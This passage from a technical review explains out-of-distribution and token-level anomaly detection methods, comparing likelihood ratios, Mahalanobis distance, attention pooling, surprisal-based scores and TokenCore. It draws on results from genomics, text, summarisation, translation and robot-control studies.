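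How well the ratio works depends on the amount of damage. With a rate of 1% and no other restriction, the two models were so similar that the ratio reached an AUROC of only 0.551 on the validation genera. The best setting combined a rate of 10% with a penalty on large weights, which discourages a network from memorising detail. With this setting, the ratio reached 0.775 on the validation genera and 0.755 on the test genera.

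Ren and colleagues chose these settings on real OOD data, which a developer may not have. They therefore repeated the choice using artificial outliers, made by mutating 10% of the bases in sequences from known bacteria, and arrived at the same settings. On the clothing images, artificial outliers led to somewhat worse settings, with an AUROC of 0.958 instead of 0.996 in a comparable run.

The following table gives the AUROC of several scores in the study, averaged over repeated runs. The ensemble averages the predictions of 20 classifiers that started from different random weights.

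| Score | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Known against new bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.734 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| ODIN | 0.752 | 0.938 | 0.697 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |

Likelihood performed worst on clothing, while the ratio performed best there and on bacteria. The ratio still ranks about one in four pairs of DNA fragments in the wrong order. At a true positive rate of 80%, it reduced the false positive rate from 66% with likelihood to 47%, which would still be far too high for a medical test.

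Mahalanobis distance did well on clothing but barely better than guessing on DNA, where its AUROC was 0.525. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because clothes and digits are distinct, whereas known and new bacteria are closely intermixed. The length of training also matters. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), where "near-OOD" means closely resembling the known classes, tracked the distance while a similar network trained on the bacteria. Its AUROC fell from 0.662 after 50,000 steps to 0.531 after 500,000, even though the classifier became more accurate. The 0.525 is therefore partly a result of when training stopped.

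The ratio and the ensemble failed on different genera. The ratio usually did better on genera genetically further from the known ones. The correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.57 for the ratio and 0.28 for the ensemble. On Lelliottia, a close relative of Escherichia and Salmonella, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.535 and the ensemble 0.866. A classifier may split its probability between the two relatives, which lowers its confidence, while a generative model may assign the DNA a high likelihood because it resembles DNA from the known genera.

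On Dietzia, the ratio reached 0.796 and the ensemble only 0.306. The four genera on which the ensemble did worst belong to the same phylum (a very broad group) as Mycobacterium, and none of the other nine known genera do. The classifiers may therefore have labelled sequences from these four genera as Mycobacterium with high confidence.

### Reading the sum position by position

For an autoregressive model, the log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term for each position:

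LLR(x) = Σ_d log [p_θ(x_d | x_<d) / p_θ₀(x_d | x_<d)]

Suppose a fragment has four bases, to which the two models give these probabilities.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Background model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Log of the ratio | 0 | 0 | 0.847 | 1.386 |

The total is 2.23 nats, all from the last two bases. But the first two bases account for about three quarters of the likelihood's total surprisal, even though neither helps distinguish the known genera from the background.

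Ren and colleagues mapped these terms for images of clothes. Background pixels dominated the total likelihood, while the pixels of the clothes contributed most to the ratio. The study doesn't include such maps for DNA, but the formula is the same.

These terms show what is familiar better than what is unfamiliar. Most clothing images had positive ratios, while the digits' ratios clustered around zero. A digit scored low because it lacked the patterns of clothing, and a missing pattern cannot be traced to a particular position. Likewise, a DNA fragment from a new genus may have a low ratio that no single base causes. Surprisal is also defined at each position and can flag odd tokens, but neither it nor the ratio terms show which bases affect the classifier's answer, because the classifier is a separate network.

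### Fine-tuned language models and their base models

A language model that a developer has fine-tuned for a particular domain comes with a ready-made reference: the base model from which it started. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text x by

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning on legal documents should raise the probability of a contract much more than that of a recipe, so the recipe gets a higher score. This ratio is inverted from the one used for bacteria, so a high value means OOD. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes this ratio among methods for detecting OOD text.

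Zhang and colleagues justify it with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the best possible test would be the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x) if the distributions of in-distribution and OOD inputs were both known. Since p_out is unknown, a detector needs a stand-in for it. Using plain likelihood amounts to choosing a uniform distribution, under which every string of characters is equally probable. Almost all such strings are gibberish, but most real OOD texts are ordinary language from another domain. A base model trained on a wide range of text is therefore a closer match to p_out.

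Gangal and colleagues (2020) had already tried the idea with two LSTMs, one of them trained on random combinations of words. Jin and colleagues (2022) tried the ratio with GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, and found that another method worked better. Zhang and colleagues used the much larger Llama 2 and Mistral models and found that the ratio did better than the published alternatives that also work without class labels. Model size may explain the difference, but the larger of their two Llama models was no better overall than the smaller.

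The table gives AUROCs for the smaller Llama model.

| In-distribution texts | OOD texts | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests that an assistant supports | Unsupported requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

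An AUROC of 0.008 means that likelihood separated the newsgroup posts from the film-review sentences almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the effect of length on a summed score, which made the long posts look less probable than the short sentences. The ratio can also depend on length, because its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Evidence of familiarity can add up over more tokens in a long post than in a single sentence, which helps the ratio in this comparison. The result for full film reviews is therefore better evidence for the method.

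The supported and unsupported requests come from CLINC150, a test set with 150 kinds of supported request. A Mahalanobis detector that used the labels of those 150 kinds scored 0.982 on this set, compared with 0.917 for the ratio. A developer who has good labels may do better with a distance-based detector.

In the text-message test, the base model is a poor stand-in for out-of-distribution data. Spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters, so both models assign their messages low probability. This signal cancels in the ratio but remains in the plain likelihood. Ganguly and colleagues object to the method partly because it assumes that the base model covers every kind of anomaly, and partly because it requires running two large models. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on spam, AUROC rose to 1.000, but this requires examples of the spam in advance.

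The ratio also performed poorly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate mathematical problems from general questions using MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics. With the ratio for the question alone, AUROC was 0.214 and 0.130 on two sets of general questions. They therefore had MetaMath answer each question and scored the answer as well. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them and ended with "The answer is: 30". Using the ratio for the answer, given the question, raised the two AUROCs to 0.739 and 0.751.

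The same formula failed for a model fine-tuned on law, with AUROCs of 0.392 and 0.131 on the same two sets of questions. Scoring the answer without the question raised these to 0.908 and 0.888. This version scored above 0.5 in every comparison in the paper's main results, so it is the safer choice, though it reached only 0.638 and 0.614 for MetaMath. A developer would need some OOD questions to find out which version works better for a particular model.

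### Pretrained models for DNA

Pretraining has also improved results on the bacteria benchmark. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, hid 15% of the bases in each fragment and trained a transformer to fill them in. They then fine-tuned it to recognise the ten known genera. Mahalanobis distance on its embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.775, and maximum softmax probability reached 0.735. An older network without pretraining reached 0.648 and 0.658, respectively.

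The 0.775 is slightly above the likelihood ratio's 0.755, but the comparison is not quite fair. Fort and colleagues added the unlabelled validation data to the pretraining set, so their transformer had already processed DNA from genera outside the known ten. They also used validation genera to choose the best point in training for each score. According to *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, the 0.775 was a peak early in fine-tuning, when the classifier's test accuracy was only 84%. Fort and colleagues report an accuracy of 90%, so the 0.775 and the 90% apparently came from different stages of training. For a fine-tuned model on this benchmark, *A Simple Fix* gives 0.559 for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.720 for the relative distance, both below the likelihood ratio.

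Training with labelled outliers gave a higher AUROC than any of these scores. Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on the embeddings and added up to 100 fragments from each of the 60 test genera to the training data. AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.885. However, these fragments came from the same genera that the detector then had to recognise as new, so the result applies to a laboratory that already has samples of the bacteria missing from its classifier, not to undiscovered bacteria.

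Researchers now pretrain much larger models on vast collections of DNA, so a natural next step would be to compare a fine-tuned genomic model with its base model. However, *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) argues that the surrounding DNA gives little information about a hidden token, so models can't learn confident predictions, and different models disagree. The paper is about prediction in general, not OOD detection, but if it is right, a likelihood ratio for DNA may depend heavily on which two models are used.

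None of these studies tests protein sequences. The same formula would apply, with 20 amino acids in place of four bases, but the background to remove would be different, and the best mutation rate might be too.

### Coronaviruses and a model trained on human data

A classifier can also signal an unfamiliar sequence by being unstable. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, compared three ways of obtaining several predictions for one input and measured how much those predictions varied:

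- A deep ensemble consists of ten networks that start from different random weights.
- A Bayesian neural network learns a range of values for each weight and draws new values for every prediction.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons in a single network for every prediction.

The standard deviation of the predictions is the uncertainty score. Unlike a likelihood, it requires no generative model of the sequence.

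The classifiers predict which of three human proteins binds to a piece of RNA. Saran and colleagues trained them on data from human cells and applied them, without retraining, to sections of eight coronavirus genomes. Uncertainty rose sharply with all three methods. For the Bayesian network, median uncertainty rose from 0.0004 on human sequences to 0.17 on viral ones. AUROC for separating viral from human sequences was 0.84 for the ensemble, 0.87 for the Bayesian network and 0.89 for dropout.

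The results were less impressive at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human sequences, the methods flagged only 26% to 41% of viral ones. Most viral sequences therefore had uncertainty scores within the normal human range.

The cause of the uncertainty is also unclear. The human sequences were binding sites, while many sections of a viral genome may contain no site for any of the three proteins. In another experiment, with artificial DNA, uncertainty rose strongly in every class when Saran and colleagues left out the patterns that proteins bind to. The scores on the viruses may therefore partly reflect missing binding sites rather than viral origin. Saran and colleagues also could not check whether the uncertain predictions were wrong, because no binding labels exist for these viruses.

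Saran and colleagues checked this on human data, with a Bayesian network for 27 proteins. They discarded predictions with an uncertainty of 0.1 or more, which left 65% of them. Average precision, a measure similar to AUPRC, improved for 20 of the 27 proteins, but its mean rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. The filter also removed a larger share of the true binding sites of rare proteins, keeping 57% for the five proteins with the least data and 68% for the five with the most.

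## One score built from token-level evidence

Distance scores such as the one from Ren and colleagues average the token embeddings first, which can hide a single strange token. Some researchers still give each input one score but base it on evidence about individual tokens.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens whose values in one direction of the embedding space are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving one token by 10 standard deviations shifts the average by 10/200, or 0.05. That is less than the normal variation in the average, which has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. The token is easy to spot before averaging, because the largest of 200 ordinary values is typically only about 2.7. Real tokens are not independent, because a transformer computes each embedding partly from the surrounding tokens. A strange word may therefore also change its neighbours'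 embeddings and shift the average further.

The average works better than the largest value when many tokens are slightly unusual. If all 200 tokens move by 0.5, the average also moves by 0.5, which is seven times its standard deviation, while the largest value rises only from about 2.7 to 3.2. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) studies the related problem of testing whether any of p variables affects an outcome when only about p^(1−α) of them do. Under some conditions, pooling the evidence from all the variables is essentially optimal if α is at most 1/2, and testing them separately is optimal if α is at least 3/4. With 200 variables, these limits correspond to about 14 and 4 relevant variables, though this is only a rough guide because the theory concerns very large p. Between the limits, both tests can fail. The paper recommends higher criticism,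 which checks whether too many values are moderately extreme, even if none stands out.

Averaging can also fail when every token is unusual, because differences can cancel. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of two tokens in two dimensions. In-distribution sequences have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't tell them apart.

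*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) explains that averaging token embeddings keeps their mean but discards their second-order statistics, which describe how the embeddings spread out and vary together. In the toy example, the two coordinates have the same sign in familiar tokens and opposite signs in OOD tokens, and averaging removes this difference. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to image detectors that average each feature over the whole picture.

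### Attention pooling

The method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, AP-OOD, begins with the Mahalanobis distance of an averaged embedding z̄ from the training mean μ. This can be written as a sum over directions:

d²(z̄, μ) = Σ_j (w_j·z̄ − w_j·μ)²

The vectors w_j are longer in directions where the training data vary less. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, the two vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 1). The point 5 units above the mean again scores 0² + 5² = 25.

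AP-OOD then replaces the plain average with a separate weighted average for each direction:

z̄_j = Σ_s a_js z_s, where a_js = exp(β w_j·z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w_j·z_t)

Here z_s is the embedding of token s, and β is a setting called the inverse temperature. When β is 0, every token has the same weight. As β increases, more of the weight goes to the tokens that lie furthest in the direction of w_j. Pooling all the tokens in the training set in the same way gives a reference point μ_j, and the distance becomes

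d²(Z) = Σ_j (w_j·z̄_j − w_j·μ_j)²

where Z is the whole set of token embeddings. Each term in this sum is called a head. The full version allows several vectors per head, called queries.

In the toy example, AP-OOD needs only one head with one vector, w, which training places near one of the two familiar kinds of token. Suppose w is at (1, 1). In a familiar sequence, nearly all the weight goes to the token near (1, 1), whose product with w is about 2. The reference value is also about 2. In an OOD sequence, both tokens have a product of about 0. The squared difference from the reference value is therefore about 0 for familiar sequences and about 4 for OOD ones.

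Attention pooling can also solve the problem of the single strange token. If β is 0.5 and w is a unit vector in the direction the token moved, that token gets about 40% of the weight. The pooled value rises from about 0.5 to about 4.3, while its standard deviation in ordinary texts is only about 0.1. But a token that moved by 10 in the opposite direction would get almost no weight, so detecting it would require another head. AP-OOD has to learn useful directions without knowing which way future inputs will differ.

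### Training with and without outliers

AP-OOD leaves the language model unchanged and learns only the vectors, by minimising

L = (1/N) Σ_i d²(Z_i) − Σ_j log ‖w_j‖²

over N in-distribution sequences. The first term makes the training sequences score low. Without the second term, the vectors could shrink to zero, which would give every input a distance of zero. With plain averaging, the second term also sets the right length for each vector. If the averages have variance v along some direction, the best squared length is 1/v, which is the scaling that the Mahalanobis distance uses.

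AP-OOD can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance exactly if β is 0, there are as many heads as embedding dimensions, and the vectors match the covariance of the training data. The proof also assumes that all sequences have the same length. Otherwise, pooling the training tokens gives long texts more influence on the reference point than short ones.

If some outliers are available, a different loss uses them. It treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a sequence is in-distribution, so each outlier adds a penalty of

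−λ log(1 − exp(−d²))

where λ sets the weight of the outliers. With λ at 1, an outlier at a squared distance of 0.01 has a penalty of about 4.6, and one at 3 has a penalty of only 0.05. Hofmann and colleagues designed this version for cases where outliers are scarce, such as translation from a less widely spoken language or recordings of faulty machines. It can learn from only a few outliers. The relative Mahalanobis distance needed at least 1,024 in their summarising test, because its background covariance matrix could not otherwise be inverted.

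### Results for summaries and translations

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on PEGASUS, a summarising model fine-tuned on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles. They trained the detector on 100,000 of these articles and gave it as many parameters as the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis method. The table gives FPR95 in percent (lower is better) for scores computed from the input. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map the averaged embeddings of familiar texts into the smallest possible sphere. Newsroom is a collection of articles from 38 news publications.

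| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Chat dialogues | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.4 | 88.5 | 51.3 | 3.1 | 60.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.69 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27.84 |
| AP-OOD | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.67 |

Almost all of the improvement over the Mahalanobis distance came from the two news collections, because Reddit posts and chat dialogues were already easy to detect. AP-OOD also did best with embeddings of the generated summaries, where its mean FPR95 was 16.3%, compared with 32.3% for Deep SVDD.

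Hofmann and colleagues got these results without training on outliers, but they used outliers to choose the settings. They picked β and the numbers of heads and queries by testing how well each version separated BBC articles from web pages. A developer with no outliers would have to choose these settings in some other way.

The gain was much smaller for translation from English to French. On the outputs, FPR95 fell from 77.08% with perplexity, the best earlier score, to 70.37% with AP-OOD. On the inputs, it fell from 80.3% with nearest neighbours to 75.3%. Most unfamiliar texts would therefore still pass. Hofmann and colleagues explain that perplexity is more competitive here than in summarising because a source sentence leaves a translator few choices, while an article can have many equally good summaries. A model's uncertainty is therefore more likely to be a sign of unfamiliarity in translation.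 The abstract in the conference listing of their paper gives slightly different figures, with reductions from 27.77% to 5.91% for summarising and from 75.19% to 68.13% for translation.

AP-OOD was also tested on Pythia-160M, a small model that continues text and has no separate encoder. It had a mean AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.776 for perplexity, but FPR95 only fell from 59% to 56%. On posts from the forum 4chan, AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.88, yet it accepted 88% of the posts as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold.

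AP-OOD is slower than the Mahalanobis distance, but it takes little time compared with generating a summary. For a batch of 32 articles, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis distance took 0.5. Encoding the articles took 28 milliseconds, and generating the summaries took about 35 seconds.

### Whether the gain comes from individual tokens

AP-OOD's results on news articles suggest that the evidence it uses is not confined to one or two tokens per article. Raising β from 0.25 to 2, which concentrates the weight on fewer tokens, increased the mean FPR95 on inputs from 4.0% to 18.2%. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 11% to 63%. On the generated summaries, however, a β of 2 did about as well as a β of 1.

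Setting β to 0 gave an FPR95 of 58.6%, worse than the 39.7% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. That version is therefore not a fair substitute for plain averaging, and its poor result doesn't show that attention pooling is essential. It apparently had 256 heads for 1,024 dimensions, too few to reproduce the Mahalanobis distance.

Results from supervised methods also suggest that averaging kept enough information to separate the sources in this test, although the detector needed training outliers to use it. Hofmann and colleagues tested the logistic regression from Ren and colleagues, which uses averaged embeddings, with 10,000 web pages as outliers. Its mean FPR95 was 0.97%, better than the 4.67% that AP-OOD achieved without training on outliers. With the same web pages, AP-OOD reached 0.11%.

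The evidence was also spread across more than one direction. Summing over all heads worked better than scoring each input by its most extreme head alone, with an FPR95 of 5.9% compared with 10.5%, although the paper's theoretical argument starts from the most extreme head.

The attention weights are a poor guide to which tokens are unusual. A token's weight depends only on how far it lies in the direction of w_j, so an ordinary token can get a high weight. Hofmann and colleagues examined the weights for one generated summary from each of the four OOD collections, using the heads with the largest deviations in each direction. Different heads gave weight to different tokens, but the researchers found it hard to attribute a summary's unfamiliarity to any one token or small group.

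### Maximum pooling

Taking a maximum is simpler than learning weights, but the result depends on whether we take it before or after scoring the tokens. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, took it before. Their method, DIME, fits a flat surface that captures most of the variation in the training embeddings, and scores a new input by its distance from that surface. To score a sentence, they took the largest value of each embedding feature across all its tokens and measured the resulting vector's distance from the surface.

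They tested it on a network that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. DIME distinguished tweets from ordinary test sentences with an AUPRC of 0.93. It reached only 0.59 for phrases made of random words from the training vocabulary, which have to be detected from how the words combine. Average pooling did about as well on tweets and slightly worse on the random phrases, so taking the maximum helped little.

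Max pooling can take each feature's maximum from a different token, so the pooled vector may not resemble any token in the sentence. It would also fail in the toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, where the largest values are about (1, 1) for both kinds of sequence, just as both averages are about (0, 0). Measuring each token's distance first and then taking the maximum would work. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the familiar tokens averages 2 for a familiar token but is about 200 for an OOD one, because familiar tokens hardly vary in the direction that separates them from OOD tokens.

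Sjögren and Trygg also scored tokens separately. DIME reached an AUPRC of at least 0.80 when distinguishing tokens in tweets from those in ordinary sentences, compared with 0.66 for the maximum softmax probability. But this test counted every token in a tweet as OOD, including any common words, so it shows that token embeddings differ between the two sources, not that DIME can find the unusual words within a tweet.

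*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes two detectors for robot models that receive camera images and an instruction and plan a fixed number of future movements, with one token for each movement. The first detector learns a separate mean and covariance for each position in the plan, measures each token's Mahalanobis distance from the mean for its position, and uses the largest distance as its score, so a single unusual token can raise the alarm. The second compares each plan with the previous one and raises the alarm if they are repeatedly inconsistent.

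Using a separate mean and covariance for each position improved the detection of failed tasks for a robot model called X-VLA. AUPRC was higher on all six real-world tasks than with one mean and covariance shared across all positions, and on one kitchen task it rose from 0.67 to 1.00. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that predicting movements further in the future is harder and requires different features. The same gain might not occur in text, where positions have no such fixed meaning and the fifth word can have any role in a sentence.

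This comparison tests the statistics, not the use of the maximum. Another detector in the study averaged its scores over all positions. Its mean AUPRC was 0.92 for X-VLA and 0.73 for a second model, compared with 0.91 and 0.72 for the maximum Mahalanobis distance. The two detectors also measure unfamiliarity differently, but these results give no evidence that taking the maximum worked better than averaging.

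The robot tests measured failure directly, unlike the tests with news articles. They also showed that the detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's internal features and planned movements may both look normal.

The best form of pooling also depends on how the model was trained. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared three inputs to a Mahalanobis detector: the average embedding, the maximum of each feature, and the embedding of the last token. The last token worked best, especially in a model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe text. The paper attributes this to the fine-tuning, which trains the model to make its decision from the last token. That token's embedding can already combine information from the rest of the text, so the model has done some of the pooling before the detector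 is applied.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compared the embeddings of text generated by language models with those of image models. Average pooling matched the image embeddings more closely than attention-based pooling, maximum pooling or any single token. This task depends on the overall meaning of a text, which may be spread over many tokens, so the result is weak evidence about how to find a rare anomaly.

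### Long inputs and false alarms

The main objection to the maximum is that a longer input has more chances to contain an extreme value. Suppose each ordinary token has a one in 1,000 chance of crossing the alarm threshold, independently of the others. An ordinary text of 200 tokens then has an 18% chance of causing a false alarm, and one of 2,000 tokens has an 86% chance. A detector that appears to pick out unfamiliar texts could therefore be responding mostly to length.

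One response is to raise the threshold for longer texts. If token scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% requires a threshold of about 3.5 standard deviations for 200 tokens and just over 4 for 2,000. A token 10 standard deviations from the mean would still be easy to detect, but one at 3.8 would be missed in the longer text. Ordinary texts contain rare names, numbers and typos, so extreme scores may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. The threshold would then have to be set from real texts of similar length.

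The robot detector avoids part of the problem because every plan has the same number of tokens. However, it still checks new plans throughout each task, and some tasks last much longer than others. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold, set from calibration data by a conformal method, because a time-varying threshold does not suit tasks of very different lengths. A constant threshold can account for repeated checks, but the false-alarm rate may rise if new tasks last longer than those in the calibration data.

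Attention pooling is a compromise, because its weights always add up to 1. In the example with β at 0.5, the pooled value of an ordinary text stays near 0.5 whether it has 200 or 2,000 tokens, whereas the largest value rises from about 2.7 to 3.4. With the strange token, the pooled value falls from 4.3 in the shorter text to about 1.1 in the longer one, which is still far outside the normal range. Length still matters, because pooled values vary more in short texts. A larger β also makes the pooled value behave more like a maximum, which brings back the original problem.

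## Flagging unusual tokens

A detector needs pooling only if it has to produce a single number. Otherwise, it can mark every token whose score crosses a threshold, so that a short anomaly stays visible however long the input is. Marks also help people decide what to do. An editor who sees "trimuph" highlighted can correct it, and a chatbot operator can remove a suspicious string from a prompt and answer the rest. In *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this argument against detectors that score whole texts, because users can't tell why a text was flagged. Spelling and grammar checkers do show where errors are, but each looks for one kind of error and needs training data for it.

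A flag indicates that a token is unusual, but doesn't show that it caused a wrong output. Some tokens, such as those that were rare in the model's training data, may be both unusual and the cause of the error.

### Scoring a token by its probability

The simplest token score is surprisal, which any autoregressive language model provides. But a token can have high surprisal either because it is odd or because many different tokens were plausible. If a text announces the winning number in a draw from 1 to 100, and the model gives each number a probability of 0.01, then whichever number comes next has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, though none would be odd. If a text begins "Once upon a", and the model gives "time" a probability of 0.99 and "tome" 0.01, then "tome" also has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, but it is probably a mistake.

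The difference lies in how uncertain the model was beforehand, which entropy measures:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and H is the average surprisal under the model's probabilities. H is 4.6 nats for the draw and 0.06 for the story. Subtracting H from the surprisal gives 0 for the winning number and about 4.5 for "tome". If the model's probabilities are right, this difference averages zero over many tokens, in both predictable and unpredictable contexts.

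An online post, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, calls the difference "surprise-surprise" and divides it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens, "tome" would score 0.42. A score of 0 is normal, a negative score means the token was very predictable, and a score near 1 means it was bizarre.

Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz proposed another correction in *Oddballness*, a paper presented at the COLING conference in 2025. In its simplest form, the oddballness of a token x is

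odd(x) = Σ_v max(p(v) − p(x), 0)

For each token more probable than x, this score adds the difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 when no other token was more probable, and close to 1 when x was almost impossible.

| | Winning number | "Once upon a tome" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Surprisal | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Entropy | 4.61 | 0.06 |
| Surprisal minus entropy | 0 | 4.55 |
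| Oddballness | 0 | 0.98 |

The corrections also help with rare names, a common source of false alarms. Suppose that after "a novel by", a model gives 100 well-known surnames a probability of 0.005 each and splits the remaining half evenly among 5,000 rare ones. A rare surname then has a surprisal of 9.2, twice that of "tome". But its surprisal minus entropy is only 2.0 and its oddballness is 0.49, so both corrected scores rate it as less odd than "tome", though still somewhat odd.

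The two corrections differ most for extremely improbable tokens. If "time" has a probability of 0.99, words with probabilities of one in ten thousand and one in ten billion both have an oddballness of about 0.99. Surprisal minus entropy is about 9 for the first word and 23 for the second. Oddballness has an upper limit, which makes it easier to use the same threshold for different texts but discards the difference between a typo and a string that no one would write.

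Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on finding grammatical errors. It did better than marking low-probability tokens when the detector had no labelled errors to learn from. This doesn't show that oddballness outperforms grammar checkers trained on such errors.

All these scores can mark the wrong position, because an autoregressive model uses only the text before each token. In "The nurses was late", the surprising word is "was", but the error may be "nurses" if the writer meant "The nurse was late". A typo can also make the next few tokens harder to predict, which spreads the high scores beyond the error. The first token has no context, so its surprisal is often high even in normal text.

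### Scoring a token by its distance from normal ones

A detector can also compare a token's embedding with a store of embeddings from normal text. Cao and colleagues' TokenCore does this. They adapted it from PatchCore, which *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced for finding defects in photographs of manufactured products.

PatchCore learns only from photographs of products without defects. A pretrained image network turns each photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each small patch, and PatchCore stores them in a memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives a typical total of about 200,000 vectors for a version with 784 patches per photograph and 200 to 300 training photographs. PatchCore keeps only a subset, chosen so that every discarded vector has a close neighbour among those it keeps.

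For a new photograph, PatchCore measures how far each patch is from its nearest neighbours in the bank. The largest distance becomes the score for the whole photograph, so one scratched patch is enough to flag it. To show where the defect is, PatchCore puts the patch scores back in their original positions, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and smooths it, as *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes.

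TokenCore replaces patches with words. It runs normal documents through BERT, stores the embedding of every word in a memory bank M, and scores a new word with embedding e by

s(e) = min_{m ∈ M} d(e, m)

where d is a distance such as the ordinary Euclidean one. A word close to any stored word counts as normal. BERT's embeddings depend on context, so the same word can be near the bank in one sentence and far from it in another.

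BERT often splits a word into several pieces, called subwords, but the labels in the tests apply to whole words. TokenCore therefore takes the largest value of each embedding feature across the pieces, to preserve a signal in any one of them. As with maximum pooling over a whole sentence, the result may not resemble any of the pieces. Cao and colleagues used the same pooling for every method they compared, so their results don't show whether it helps.

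TokenCore also gives each document a score, but it averages the word scores where PatchCore would take the maximum.

### How well TokenCore finds odd words

Cao and colleagues built three test sets with labels for individual words:

- The first contains 4,518 text messages. In 393 of them, the researchers had inserted random strings such as "jasdhnjsdb".
- The second contains 1,100 Google Maps reviews of one restaurant. In the 50 negative reviews, the researchers marked the words that expressed strong criticism.
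- The third contains 300 sentences, of which 30 have grammatical errors.

In each case, half of the normal documents went into the training set. The comparison included six other detectors, all using the same BERT embeddings. LUNAR is a neural network that learns from distances to nearest neighbours. Isolation Forest measures how few random splits separate a word from the others. ECOD checks how far a word lies in the tails of each feature's distribution. The table gives AUROCs for individual words, with the mean AUPRC in the last column.

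| Detector | Random strings | Criticism | Grammar | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.036 |
| LUNAR | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.034 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.047 |
| ECOD | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.048 |

TokenCore had the best mean AUROC by a narrow margin, but Isolation Forest and ECOD both had a better mean AUPRC. All the AUPRCs were very low, partly because odd words can make up less than 1% of a text. An editor who checked the flagged words would spend most of the time on ordinary ones.

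The grammar result is weak evidence for any of the methods. The test had only 30 incorrect sentences, so TokenCore's lead over the next best detector, 0.64 against 0.62, could be due to chance. The comparison also left out surprisal and oddballness, although oddballness was tested separately on grammatical errors. Without a shared test, it isn't clear whether probabilities or distances work better for this task.

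The marked words in the reviews are unusual only relative to the training data. "Awful" is a common English word, and a memory bank that included negative reviews would contain many close neighbours for it. TokenCore's results therefore depend on which text its developer chooses to treat as normal. This can help a company find complaints, but the marked words aren't necessarily errors.

TokenCore's poor result on random strings is the most surprising, because a person would spot them immediately. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the way language models learn. BERT's embeddings mainly represent meaning, so they smooth over differences in spelling and form. A misspelt word may have an embedding close to that of the correct word, which is helpful for most purposes but not for finding the misspelling. The researchers give the same explanation for the poor results on grammar.

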